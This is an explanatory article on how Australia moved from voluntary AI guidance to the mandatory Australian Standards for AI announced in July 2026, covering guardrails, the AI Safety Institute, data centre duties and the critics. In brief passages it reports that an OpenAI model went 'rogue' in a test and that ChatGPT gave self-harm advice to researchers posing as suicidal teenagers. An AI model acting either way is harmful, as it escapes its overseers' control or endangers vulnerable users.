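# The Australian Standards for AI: from voluntary guidance to mandatory law

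## What Australia relied on before July 2026

The Australian Standards for AI are a planned set of mandatory national rules for artificial intelligence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced them on 15 July 2026, along with an Office of AI in his department to coordinate their design. As of early December 2026, no bill had appeared, but the government says it aims to introduce one early in 2027.

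*Australian AI Update* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, described the announcement as a reversal, since Australia had until then relied on voluntary documents and existing laws. It was the government's second change of direction in under eight months. In September 2024 the government had proposed binding duties for high-risk AI, but its national plan of December 2025 left them out.

### Basic terms

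Voluntary guidance is advice that a government publishes and that companies can ignore without penalty. A statutory duty comes from an Act of Parliament, and a regulator or court can punish anyone who breaches it. In practice the distinction is less clear, because a customer can make guidance binding between the parties by writing it into a contract, and a government can favour companies that follow it. General laws also apply regardless of the guidance. For example, an employer whose hiring software discriminates by race breaks anti-discrimination law, even though that law doesn't mention AI.

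AI training is the computation that turns a large amount of data into a model. The trained model then runs each time someone asks it a question or gives it a task. Different companies often do these two jobs, often in different countries. The Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, noted in *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) that most training takes place overseas, where Australian law does not apply. Australian policy documents call a company that builds or trains a model a "developer" and one that uses it to provide a product or service a "deployer". Most Australian businesses that use AI are deployers.

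Australia is a federation, which matters most for data centres. The Constitution lets the national government, known as the Commonwealth, legislate on listed subjects, including copyright, telecommunications, corporations and overseas trade. The states control most other subjects, including land-use planning, water supply and much of electricity regulation. Where a valid Commonwealth law and a state law conflict, the Commonwealth law prevails. The Commonwealth can therefore write copyright rules for AI without the states, but a company building a data centre normally needs planning approval from a state, and water and a grid connection under rules that the states largely control.

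### Principles, then a voluntary standard

In 2019, the federal industry department published the first national instrument, a set of eight AI Ethics Principles that organisations could ignore without consequence. The principles asked organisations that design or use AI to respect human wellbeing, human-centred values, fairness, privacy and security, reliability and safety, transparency, people's ability to contest decisions, and accountability.

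In 2023 the government asked the public whether this was enough. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024) reports an "overwhelming view" in the submissions that voluntary compliance with the principles was no longer enough in high-risk settings. In its interim response of January 2024, the government concluded much the same about voluntary commitments from companies.

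The department then did two things on the same day, 5 September 2024. It published the *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024), and it opened consultation on a mandatory version. The voluntary standard consists of ten "guardrails", which ask an organisation to:

1. set up and publish an accountability process, with an overall owner for AI use;
2. identify and reduce risks through a continuing process;
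3. protect its AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems, and monitor them once they are in use;
5. make sure that humans can oversee a system and intervene;
6. tell people about AI-enabled decisions, AI interactions and AI-generated content;
7. give affected people a way to challenge a use or an outcome;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other companies in the supply chain;
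9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. consult the people with a stake in the system, with attention to safety, diversity, inclusion and fairness.

The guardrails applied to every organisation in the AI supply chain, but the Department of Industry, Science and Resources wrote the first version mainly for deployers, who had told it they most needed help. It added procurement advice so that a business buying an AI system could require its supplier, by contract, to follow the guardrails. The text often uses "must", but there was no penalty for failing to comply. The department warned businesses that the standard set expectations for what future legislation might look like, so a company that adopted it early would have less to change later.

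### The mandatory guardrails

Ed Husic, then Minister for Industry and Science, released the proposal for mandatory guardrails. In a statement reproduced in the ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes ‘Mandatory Guardrails’ for High-Risk AI*, he said Australians knew that AI could do great things but wanted protections "if things go off the rails".

Nine of the ten mandatory guardrails closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth replaced consultation with a conformity assessment. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, an organisation would have to show that it met the other nine, and it would have to do so again periodically and after any major change. The developer, an outside assessor or a government body might carry out the assessment.

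Whether a system counted as high-risk would depend largely on its use. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources considered effects on a person's rights, health and safety, and legal position. Software that scores workers' performance to decide whether they keep their jobs might qualify, but software that fills in payroll forms probably would not. General-purpose models can be used for many tasks, and nobody can foresee them all, so the department proposed applying the guardrails to every such model. It also asked whether some models should face fewer or different guardrails.

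Several of these duties would have applied to training. Developers would have had to disclose their data sources and test general-purpose models by trying to elicit dangerous capabilities. Anyone training a large state-of-the-art model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to report the training run to the government.

The department set no penalties. Those depended on which of three legislative routes the government took, and it consulted on all of them.

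| Route | How it would work | Who would enforce it | Main drawback, in the department's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain by domain | Agencies write the guardrails into the laws they already administer | Existing regulators | Slow and uneven, and some regulators might give AI a low priority |
| Framework law | One Act defines high-risk AI and the guardrails, which take effect once other laws refer to them | Existing regulators, with their existing penalties | Gaps remain wherever existing laws stop, which may leave out developers |
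| AI Act | One Act imposes the duties directly across the economy | A new AI regulator, or an existing one with wider powers | Possible duplication of other laws, plus the time and cost of setting up a regulator |

The case for acting rested on two gaps in existing law. Many Australian laws put obligations on the business that uses an AI system, not on the company that built it. They also tend to apply after harm has occurred, whereas the department wanted some duties to apply before release. The department called the regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for the distinct risks of AI. The consultation lasted a month, and *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports 275 published submissions by 17 October 2024.

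### Why the government dropped them

No bill followed. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission published an interim report that urged the government to pause all work on the mandatory guardrails, as the law firm Allens reported in *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint* (2025). The Commission wanted agencies to start with "gap analyses", which would identify harms from AI that existing laws miss, then fix those laws where possible, and to turn to AI-specific law only as the last step.

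The Productivity Commission's final report, dated 10 December 2025, made three objections to the guardrails. First, they would have applied to all high-risk uses, regardless of what existing law already covered or what a new law not specific to AI might do. Second, they would have classed general-purpose models above an unspecified technical threshold as inherently high-risk, which could catch everyday tools such as ChatGPT. Third, they would have regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping, whereas the Commission wanted rules about outcomes. A medical device maker that already has to test its product would do the paperwork twice, with no gain in safety. The Commission considered the same ten guardrails sensible as voluntary advice.

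Its preferred model was the 2024 change to the Criminal Code on sexual deepfakes. Parliament made it an offence to share sexual images of a person, real or fake, without their consent. The offence targets the harm, and it will still apply when the technology changes.

The Commission also worried that the prospect of regulation was holding back investment, but the evidence for this is weaker. It came largely from companies and an industry association, and they complained partly about not knowing what the government would do. The accounting software company MYOB, for example, asked for clarity on timelines, the definition of high risk and where legal responsibility would sit. A firm decision for or against regulation would have settled much of this. The Commission conceded that it was uncertain how much policy had to do with Australian businesses' slow adoption of AI.

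Some supporters of the gap analyses opposed the pause. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, a response to the interim report, backed the analyses and even AI-specific law as a last resort, but opposed stopping work on the guardrails because the technology was moving so fast. The Human Technology Institute, a research centre at the University of Technology Sydney, told the Commission that the analyses and the work on guardrails could proceed in parallel. The Commission replied that rules designed before the analyses could not show how they would fit with other laws.

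On 21 October 2025 the National AI Centre, a government body that helps businesses adopt AI, simplified the government's voluntary advice by replacing the ten guardrails with six "essential practices" in its *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). An organisation should decide who is accountable, understand the effects of its AI and plan for them, manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor its systems, and keep humans in control. The guidance now covers developers too. In the version for beginners, a small firm can start with a few steps under each practice, such as naming a senior leader, writing an AI policy and keeping a register of its AI systems. There is still no penalty for ignoring the guidance, and the beginners' version no longer includes the hint about future legislation.

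In the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey cited by the law firm Maddocks, 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI performance, but only 29% had put responsible practices in place. This suggests that, under voluntary guidance, persuading businesses of the principles was easier than getting them to put those principles into practice. The survey doesn't show how many would have adopted responsible practices with no guidance, or under a legal duty.

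The government decided against a standalone AI law in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025), which it released on 2 December 2025. The plan aims to capture the opportunities of AI, spread its benefits and keep Australians safe. It is mostly a programme for government and created no new duties for companies. Its safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, does not mention the mandatory guardrails or explain why the government was dropping them, so the reasons have to be inferred from its case for relying on existing laws and regulators. The government argued that Australia already had strong and "largely technology-neutral" laws, and that existing regulators knew their own sectors and could respond flexibly to particular harms as they emerged. It said it would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary.

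A company that ignored the plan was therefore bound only by existing laws, though some of those have real force. Under the Online Safety Act, the eSafety Commissioner enforces industry codes that cover some generative AI services. From 10 December 2026, the Privacy Act will require organisations it regulates to explain in their privacy policies how they use personal information in substantially automated decisions.

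In the fifteen months after the department called the system unfit for purpose, some of the legal reviews came back with reassuring results. The Treasury found that consumers have the same protections for AI products as for any others, with minor points to clarify, and the medicines regulator judged its own legislation largely appropriate. Those reviews cover products in use, so they do little to close the other gap from 2024, the shortage of duties on the companies that build the models. The sequence of events suggests that the Commission's interim report also helped to settle the government's position, though the safety chapter does not credit it. The Commission's final report welcomed the plan but came out eight days after it, too late to influence it.

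### The AI Safety Institute

Shortly before the plan came out, the industry minister Tim Ayres and his assistant minister Andrew Charlton announced an AI Safety Institute, rather than a law, to address the risks of advanced models. It would study both "upstream" risks, which come from how developers build and train a model, and "downstream" harms, which people suffer when someone uses it. Its tasks include testing frontier models (the most advanced ones), sharing its findings with ministers and regulators, advising on gaps in the law and working with similar institutes abroad.

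Over the following months, the government narrowed its description of the institute's role. Ayres and Charlton promised in their original release, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, that it would have the capability "to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". By the time of the plan, its role was to support existing regulators in doing so. In April 2026 the Australian Government (2026), replying to a Senate committee's report on AI, stated that the institute "will not be a regulator". None of these three accounts mentions a power to demand access to a model or to fine its developer. A company that disregards the institute's findings risks enforcement only if another regulator has a law that covers the case.

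The same reply put the funding at A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, then A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The first four years average about A$7.5 million a year, which is modest for a body that has to test frontier models and advise every regulator in the country.

### Expectations for data centres

Data centres got their own document. They used about 2% of the power in Australia's main electricity grid in 2024, and the market operator's projections have their demand tripling by 2030. On 23 March 2026 the energy minister Chris Bowen joined Ayres and Charlton in issuing the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). There are five:

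- **National interest.** Operators should benefit the economy and local communities, protect sensitive data, and take account of national security.
- **Energy.** New centres should not push up energy prices. Developers should secure new clean generation or storage to offset their demand, pay their share of transmission and distribution costs, use power efficiently and help to manage peaks in demand.
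- **Water.** They should use efficient cooling and non-drinking water where possible, pay their share of infrastructure costs, prepare for drought and report their water use openly.
- **Jobs.** They should create secure, well-paid work and train Australians through apprenticeships and similar routes.
- **Research.** Companies that supply computing power on a large scale should offer it on favourable terms to Australian start-ups, small innovative firms, researchers and charities, and should invest in local skills and suppliers.

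The document covers new or expanded developments, from sites that rent space to several tenants up to the largest AI computing centres. It excludes small local facilities and those a business runs on its own premises for its own use. It does not give a megawatt threshold for "small".

These expectations are not legally binding, as the law firm HWL Ebsworth noted in *Australia’s new AI data centre expectations come with a green price tag*, but the Commonwealth said it would give priority in its regulatory assessments to the proposals that matched them most closely. An energy-intensive project that fell short would lose that priority, though it could still win approval. How much the priority is worth to a developer depends on how long projects wait for Commonwealth assessment and whether the project needs one. For a project held up mainly by state planning or a grid connection, it is worth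 almost nothing. The government also promised to work with the states to bring the expectations into their processes, which would matter much more.

### The defence of having no single regulator

In the first half of 2026, Charlton gave the fullest public argument for this arrangement in his *Keynote speech to the HTI Symposium on Regulatory Certainty for AI Adoption*, delivered to the Human Technology Institute, which had wanted work on the guardrails to continue. He said that he and Ayres were often asked why there was no general AI law or central AI authority, and he gave two reasons.

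One of his reasons was that AI touches every part of government, so a single AI agency would overlap with every other regulator. Either they would duplicate each other's work, or the existing agencies would decide that AI was no longer their problem. He preferred to make every agency answerable for AI in its own field, with the AI Safety Institute supplying the technical knowledge. His other reason was that a single AI Act "could be out of date the moment it gets passed".

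The worry about agencies stepping back is serious, and good drafting alone would not remove it from an AI Act. Duplication is easier to deal with. In 2024 the department suggested that an AI Act could exempt sectors whose own laws did the same job, as a Canadian bill proposed. The argument from speed also applies to the many separate laws the government was relying on. They can go out of date just as an Act can, and the department had warned that amending them one by one might be slower.

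Charlton did not rule out a change of mind. He said he was explaining why the government had chosen not to introduce such a law "up to this point".

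## What the Prime Minister announced and the government's case for it

The arrangement that Charlton defended lasted until 15 July 2026, when Albanese gave a speech at the University of Sydney, *AI in Australia's interests*. He promised to bring the Data Centre Expectations into one regulatory framework, "clear, consistent and mandatory". A media release with the same title from Albanese, Ayres and Charlton gave a shorter version that differs slightly from the speech. Neither text is a draft law, and Parliament had yet to pass the "legal obligation" that Albanese spoke of.

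### What he promised

The most definite promises were environmental. Albanese said the next generation of large data centres would have a legal obligation to underwrite new power supply, which means guaranteeing the finance or the purchases that get it built. They would have to pay their full share of grid connection costs, put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and build renewable generation and "firming", the storage or backup plant that supplies power when wind and sun do not. They would also have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The media release adds to the speech a duty to cut power use when the grid needs it, but omits the requirement to put in as much energy as they take out, which is probably the most demanding of the obligations.

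These duties would cover new projects only. "You can't retrofit," said Albanese in a *Radio interview* with ABC Sydney.

The promise on siting is harder to classify, but as of July 2026 it is best read as an aim. In the speech, Albanese said the standards would set "clear rules" on where large data centres go. According to the release, the federal government would only work with the states to get them built in the most appropriate places. When an ABC radio host asked whether a site near a Sydney metro station was appropriate, Albanese answered that planning was the responsibility of state and local government.

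The strongest social promise was to creators. Albanese said that AI companies should not train models on Australian creative work or journalism unless its creators control the use and the price, and that "our laws will spell that out, plain as day". He did not specify what legal duty this would create. When asked on radio whether copyright law would have to change, he said the government would examine whatever was necessary. Communities were promised "genuine" engagement, but no procedure for it was set out.

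Workers got no new legal protection. Albanese said the employment minister was talking to employers, workers and unions, but Maddocks noted that he made no specific announcements on the subject. That evening, in a *Television interview* on the ABC's *7.30*, the presenter Sarah Ferguson asked him whether he supported the unions' call for enforceable agreements requiring businesses to consult staff before introducing AI. He replied that enterprise bargaining already encouraged businesses and staff to work together, and that successful businesses "bring their workforce with them".

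Nearly all of the economic announcements were aims. Albanese wanted frontier AI investment, more AI development in Australia, and secure jobs that outlast the construction boom. He cited an employment department analysis from the week before, which found that some roles were changing but that graduate employment was high and software jobs were growing. He also committed governments to faster approvals and a simpler way for companies to prove compliance. These commitments respond to a complaint from the industry. In a 2026 brief for a meeting with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, the Treasury recorded that data centre investors often object to slow environmental and planning approvals, and to state and council control of approval systems.

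The security promises were also aims. Albanese warned against "subcontracting our sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies", called AI an urgent priority for the defence force, and said ministers were working with the Five Eyes, Australia's intelligence partnership with the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the speech, he announced no duty to test a model for dangerous capabilities or to report an incident. Albanese and colleagues did say companies would find it easier to show they had met requirements including "safety", but they didn't explain what the safety requirements would be.

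Ferguson pointed out that Canada was spending $2 billion on its own computing capacity and asked why Australia wasn't doing the same. Albanese said the investment would be overwhelmingly private, and that sovereignty would come from Australian standards and rules. So he used "sovereignty" to mean control over the terms on which foreign companies build, which is much less than owning the computers or the models. Sue Keay, director of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, welcomed the announcements but found them "very light on detail" about public investment, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

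### The Office of AI

The Office of AI was the only thing Albanese set up immediately. It began work on 15 July inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which coordinates policy across the government. The office works with Ayres, Charlton and the industry department, and brings together other ministers' AI work on energy, copyright, productivity, workplaces, schools, online safety and defence. Albanese compared this with the coordinated approaches governments developed for civil aviation in the 1920s and genetics in the 1990s.

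Albanese said on *7.30* that Cabinet, rather than the Office, would settle the disputed questions, and that the Office was "a coordination body at the highest level of government". The change therefore contradicts Charlton's earlier argument less than it first appears to. One of his worries was that other agencies would stop treating AI as their own problem, and they have little excuse to do so if a small unit designs the rules and leaves them to apply those rules. In July it was unclear whether the Office would keep to that role. Mansour, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *From Principles to Power Points*, a briefing by the law firm Clayton Utz, pointed out that the government had not defined whether the Office would coordinate, set standards or enforce them.

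According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page, the Office will "design and legislate" the new standard and "unlock AI training in Australia". The second task means persuading companies that train large models to do so in Australia, where little of that work now happens. The Office will therefore set conditions for the same companies it is trying to attract. Governments often combine these jobs, and someone who knows what investors will tolerate may write more workable rules. But when a company says that a particular condition would make it go elsewhere, the Office will have a reason to give way. The only safeguard against this in the July documents is that Cabinet makes the final decision.

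Angus Taylor, the opposition leader, was dismissive. All Albanese had done in practical terms, he said, was to create "an office in an office".

### The government's case

Albanese's argument starts with the land, power and cooling needed by the computers that train and run AI models. A finished model can reach Australian users from anywhere, but a country that has these resources can attach conditions to their use. "That means we can set the terms," he said. Australia has space, sunlight, a stable legal system and close security ties with the United States, and companies were clearly interested. Shortly before the speech, Capital Brief's *Turning point* covered reports that Anthropic was seeking 1.4 gigawatts of capacity from local operators, nearly as much as the entire existing Australian industry had.

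Three weeks later Charlton, in his *ANU Crawford School of Public Policy Annual Lecture*, supplied the economics. He estimated that Australians already spend between A$5 billion and A$8 billion a year on AI, most of it overseas, and that the figure could plausibly reach A$20–40 billion within a decade. He then followed a dollar that a customer pays to a frontier AI company:

| Where the dollar goes | Charlton's estimate |
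|---|---|
| Electricity | about 5 cents |
| Data centre buildings, cooling and power equipment | about 10 cents |
| Chips, servers and networking | 35–45 cents |
| Engineers, software, model development, intellectual property and returns to investors | 40–50 cents |

A country that supplies only the power and the buildings is competing for about 15 cents. Charlton proposed using that share to bargain for some of the rest. He said that he and Ayres were working to make the March expectation about computing capacity for start-ups and researchers a requirement. Local firms could then build models and applications that they would otherwise be unable to train.

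Charlton called his numbers indicative, and there are no official statistics on AI imports to check them against. If they are roughly right, they strengthen the case for bargaining, since hosting alone earns so little. But they don't show that Australia will get much from bargaining, which depends on how badly the companies need Australia in particular. Belinda Dennett, who runs the industry body Data Centres Australia, cautioned that the Anthropic investment might not go ahead, and said the practical questions were reliable power and the speed of grid connections. The government also has no leverage over a company that serves Australian customers entirely from data centres abroad, because the company needs nothing from it.

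The government also argued for setting rules before companies build. Albanese said Australia could not let them build "whatever they want, wherever they want" and then try to reopen negotiations. He compared AI with social media, which Australia had announced it would ban for under-16s in 2024, and asked his audience to imagine that the world had set such limits a decade earlier. Charlton described the approach as acting "before the concrete is poured, not after".

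This is the most convincing part of the case, because a finished data centre can't be moved and its owner has no reason to agree to pay for a new wind farm once the power is on. But the same reasoning means that every month of delay does harm. The government planned to legislate in 2027, and the standards would cover only new proposals. Hamish Macdonald, the host of the ABC Sydney interview, put the queue in New South Wales alone at something like 44 projects seeking 11 gigawatts. Albanese replied that many of the centres under construction were smaller, and that one would hope the states had thought about energy before approving them. His answer was about centres already approved. A large project that wins approval before the law starts could escape the standards altogether unless the bill expressly deals with it.

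Albanese also argued that national standards would make approvals clearer and faster, and that certainty is the "number one thing that investors look for". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes how approval differs between states: New South Wales treats large data centres as state significant developments, Victoria commonly sends major proposals to a minister for assessment, and South Australia uses a pathway for essential infrastructure. A company comparing sites has to learn each system.

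On *7.30* he added a second reason. Without a national rule, he said, a company can offer to choose one state over another in return for a bigger incentive. Common conditions would limit this bidding between states. Both reasons are sound, but the second is less attractive to investors who expect to benefit from the bidding.

*Getting it right* (2026), the consultation paper the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet published in September, describes standards that "complement, not duplicate" state and territory planning processes. A developer would still go through the New South Wales or Victorian system, but would also have to meet national conditions. This would be simpler than the current process if the states dropped their own overlapping conditions, but would add another layer if they kept them. In *Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, the law firm Corrs Chambers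 Westgarth said a critical question was whether the national standards would override state frameworks or operate alongside them.

The government did not propose a general AI law. Albanese said it was not trying to "legislate for every possible eventuality or risk", because Australia might then miss out on investment altogether. He preferred a framework that would let the government keep pace with change, learn from other countries and deal with issues "in real time". He kept the National AI Plan's reasoning on this point but dropped its conclusion that existing laws were enough for data centres.

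Albanese offered no evidence that a broader law would drive investors away, and the Productivity Commission's evidence for this had come largely from the companies themselves. The promise of certainty is also in tension with rules that officials can adjust in real time, because an investor cannot rely on them for the life of a data centre. The usual solution is to fix the main duties in an Act and leave technical details to regulations, but Albanese didn't say what would go in each. Mansour and colleagues thought it unclear how much practical certainty businesses would get.

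### What changes from the voluntary approach

Clayton Utz's lawyers saw the change of "legal character" as the most significant part of the announcement, because the standards would make compliance mandatory where the existing documents are voluntary. The September consultation narrowed who would have to comply. According to Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, the first proposals cover data centres of 30 megawatts or more and include safety conditions for frontier AI training.

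| | Voluntary AI guidance, 2019–2025 | Data Centre Expectations, March 2026 | Australian Standards for AI, as proposed by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Nobody; it addresses any organisation that builds or uses AI | Nobody; they address developers of new or expanded data centres | Large new data centres, and companies that carry out AI training in Australia |
| What it asks for | Good practice, such as clear responsibility, testing and human control | Clean power, careful water use, good jobs, and computing capacity for local researchers and start-ups | For data centres: power, water, cost, community and training requirements. For AI training: conditions on safety, local investment and support for creators |
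| Who checks | The organisation itself | Commonwealth agencies, when they decide which projects to assess first | Not settled; Albanese spoke of a "condition of approval", and many of the approvals come from states and councils |
| What happens on breach | Nothing, unless the conduct also breaks a contract or an existing law | The project loses priority in Commonwealth assessments | Not settled in July; a project might fail to win approval, but the government named no penalty |

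The two unsettled entries matter more than the rest of that column. Checking a duty once, at approval, works well for a grid connection fee but badly for water use or energy generation, which continue for decades and can drift. On *7.30*, Ferguson asked who would be responsible for making sure that a data centre did not exceed its energy or water use, and Albanese said it would be a condition of approval. That may be adequate if the conditions require continuing reports and carry fines, as they can, and if someone reads the reports.

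The first mandatory duties would apply to infrastructure and AI training, not to ordinary business use of AI. A bank that screens loan applications with a model, or a shop that answers customers with a chatbot, would have no new duties under the standards as the government has described them. This is nearly the opposite of the 2024 guardrails, which depended largely on how risky a use was. The worker-scoring software that might have counted as high-risk under the 2024 guardrails falls outside the new standards. Even if the company that built it also trains frontier models in Australia, the conditions would apply only to the training.

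In early advice to companies, Mansour and colleagues told boards that, once the standards became law, they would need assurance that management could identify where the business used AI and show that it complied. Nothing in the speech or the release puts such a duty on a company that only uses AI, but the advice is sensible under privacy law and directors' duties, which already apply.

Ordinary use of AI may become subject to new duties through a separate programme from six ministers, which Rowland, Wells and colleagues announced on 20 July in *AI Consumer safety priorities*. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) lists its five parts: a digital duty of care for online services, further privacy reform, AI safety at work, a review of consumer law, and a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies. The consumer law review covers shops that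 use surveillance data to set individual prices, and AI agents that buy things on a person's behalf. Each part has its own minister and timetable, so a business could face new AI rules even if the Australian Standards for AI never apply to it. Neely, who writes on governance, sees a danger that none of the measures will feel urgent to company boards because each looks narrow.

### Is it a world first?

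The government made this claim in at least three versions. In the speech, Albanese said Australia would be "the first country in the world" to put "these issues" under one national framework. "These issues" most naturally refers to the location, energy and water obligations of data centres, which he had just discussed. In the media release, the government said a framework for "large data centres and AI training" would be "the first to be legislated by a government worldwide". By August, Charlton was saying only that Australia would be "among the first countries in the world" to put energy, water, siting, national interest, workforce and innovation into one framework.

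News reports varied even more. Pinsent Masons' *Australia data centres to become ‘net-generators’ under proposed reforms* covered only location, energy and water. ChannelNews' *Albanese Unveils ‘World-First’ AI Office* reported the government's claim to be the first to bring the economic, social, security and environmental impacts of AI under a single framework.

That last version would be hard to defend, because the European Union and South Korea both had general AI laws well before any Australian bill. Clayton Utz's *Transparency and explainability in AI systems* explains that the EU's AI Act came into force in 2024, with its duties taking effect in stages. The Act regulates AI across the whole economy according to risk and puts separate duties on the providers of general-purpose models. Those duties already have some force. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) reported in September that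 the EU's AI Office had sent such providers more than 30 requests for information. The EU is not a country, but South Korea is, and its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

The speech's claim that Australia is first holds against the European and Korean AI laws, which concern models and their uses. Neither law regulates where data centres are built or requires their operators to underwrite power stations. In April 2026 the European Commission was still consulting on how to measure AI's energy use, according to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Laws about data centres are a more relevant test of the claim, however, and Germany has had binding energy rules for data centres since 2023. The combination of siting, power and water in one national law may be new.

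The release's version is weaker because it includes AI training. The European Act already regulates companies that train general-purpose models, and the Korean law imposes safety duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation. Again, only the combination with data centre rules could be a first. All three versions are also predictions, since another country could pass such a law before Australia does.

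### Why July 2026

The Labor Party's national conference, which meets once each parliamentary term to set the party's platform, strongly influenced the date of the speech. It was due to open in Adelaide the following week. Capital Brief, a business news site, judged that more than half of the speech was a "rebuttal to unions", with the rest divided between wooing investors and reassuring artists and media companies. De Silva reported in *Labor national conference will discuss AI at annual three-day event in Adelaide* that government sources hoped the speech would mollify some of the delegates.

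De Silva reports that the Transport Workers Union sought human oversight of safety-critical functions, along with retraining and income protection for drivers who lose their jobs. The media union wanted creators to receive a guaranteed share of the revenue when publishers or record labels strike deals with AI companies. The Electrical Trades Union wanted Australia to build its own energy supply for data centres and heavy industry. In *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025), the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national federation, had already called for employers to reach agreements with staff, including guarantees on job security, before bringing in new AI.

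Other pressures had been building for longer. In *Anthony Albanese’s artificial intelligence pivot to aggressive government regulation*, Rintoul mentions the party's review of the 2025 election, which warned about AI and disinformation in future campaigns, and the deepfakes that mocked the government's capital gains tax changes after the May budget. AI companies had also spent at least eighteen months asking for concessions on land, law, energy and water, and Inside Story described them as lately "knocking more forcefully". One company was reportedly asking for as much capacity as the whole industry had, so the government needed to decide its terms whether or not Labor had a conference coming up.

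Albanese presented the decision as the result of an orderly process. He told *7.30* that Cabinet had made it earlier that week, after more than one discussion and a lot of consultation. His account is compatible with the political explanation. The conference is a good reason for giving the speech on 15 July, while the surge in data centre proposals better explains why the first duties concern power and water rather than, say, automated hiring.

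Fear of advanced AI escaping control seems to have played little part in the government's case. As the conference was ending, Albanese agreed in a *Television interview* on the ABC's *Insiders* that an OpenAI model going rogue in a test was one of the reasons Australia needed standards. But the interviewer said the incident happened only a few days earlier, after the speech, and the speech contains no rule that would have applied to it.

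The unions got part of what they had asked for. In the ACTU's *Unions welcome PM’s AI intervention* (2026), secretary Sally McManus said unions had called for the data centre expectations to become mandatory, and described the move in that direction as "a win for workers". The announcement did not include the enforceable workplace agreements they had also sought, which would have reached far more of her members.

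## The case that the standards cover too little

The dispute over what the standards should cover goes beyond the enforceable workplace agreements that unions failed to win in July. The standards would regulate how companies build data centres and train models, but most people encounter AI when an organisation uses it on them. Several critics therefore want a general AI law, a single Act that would impose duties on any organisation, in any industry, that builds AI or uses it for important decisions.

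### The argument in three steps

1. AI often does its harm at the point of use. An employer rejects an applicant, a bank refuses a loan, a hospital puts a patient too far down a waiting list, or police stop the wrong person.
2. The standards would put duties on large data centres and on companies that train models.
3. Most people harmed by AI would therefore gain no new right against the organisation that used it.

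A case from the shop workers' union, recounted in *We are walking and chewing gum at the same time* (Middleton, 2026), illustrates the first step. A supermarket gave a worker with thirty years' experience a written warning for scanning products inaccurately, based on alerts from an AI monitoring system. The worker did not know what error rate was acceptable, how anyone checked the alerts or what triggered discipline. Even if the developer had tested the system thoroughly, the worker would have been no better informed, because the employer decided how to use the alerts and how much to explain.

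The first step is true of many harms, but some start with the developer. In a June *Four Corners* report, Australia's ABC News (2026) described a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in which researchers posed as suicidal teenagers. ChatGPT gave them advice on self-harm within two minutes. OpenAI replied that it had safeguards and was strengthening them. No employer or bank had any part in those conversations, and the obvious remedy is rules for the companies behind chatbots.

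The best evidence for the second step comes from Ayres, the minister helping to design the standards. On the day of the Prime Minister's speech, Karvelas asked him in *Interview with Patricia Karvelas, ABC Afternoon Briefing* whether his predecessor, Ed Husic, had been right to push for guardrails. He replied that the Prime Minister had announced standards for large data centres. When she asked whether workers would get a bigger say over AI, he gave much the same answer and pointed to industrial relations law. The opposition's Aaron Violi called the interview "really confusing" and concluded that "this is a legislation for data centres", according to Rintoul in *Australia’s new AI plan puts big tech companies ahead of Aussies*.

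That was a fair reading in July, but the plan has since expanded. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reported in November that the rules would include breach reporting and independent checks of frontier models. But these duties would fall on the companies that make the models, so the second step of the argument still holds.

The third step is also correct but incomplete. A person who gains no new right from the standards may already have one under another law, or may soon get one, and the government's reply depends on this.

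### What the critics want

Husic is the best-known advocate of a general law. In June 2025, a month after he lost his ministry, he told a business summit, "I reckon we should have at least our own AI Act," InnovationAus reported. According to ABC News, the Act he had planned was meant to minimise harm to children, protect physical and mental wellbeing, and preserve civil liberties and judicial rights.

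A year later, he told *Four Corners* that the government had put AI regulation in the "too hard" basket and moved from recognising the risk to "a hands-off approach". He blamed American pressure, saying that Donald Trump and Elon Musk were already attacking Australia's social media laws and the government "blinked". On the morning of Albanese's speech, SBS News' *Albanese reveals 'world-first' AI plan amid 'doomed to failure' call* (2026) attributed the "doomed to failure" criticism to someone inside Labor, then covered Husic's view of the plan.

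Ayres told *Four Corners* that the change of policy had nothing to do with the Trump administration, and cited the under-16s social media law as proof that the government would regulate big technology companies. Husic had left the ministry months before the National AI Plan came out, so his account of its motives is an informed guess. Later events also count against his account. Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, reports that Parliament passed a new online safety bill even though American diplomats had formally objected to parts of it in September 2026. The government may still have been more cautious in 2025, but whether a general law is a good idea doesn't depend on its motives.

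Henry Fraser, a law academic at Queensland University of Technology, wrote in late July that the government had turned to existing laws without acknowledging that its own consultation had found them inadequate. That consultation was part of two and a half years' work on the guardrails. The government also spent 15 months and $200,000 convening a body of AI experts, which it scrapped in February 2026. Fraser wants someone to be in charge of the whole agenda. He would give the AI Safety Institute more money, more independence and stronger powers to hold both providers and users of AI accountable. These changes would achieve much of what a general law is meant to achieve, whether or not Parliament put them in a single Act.

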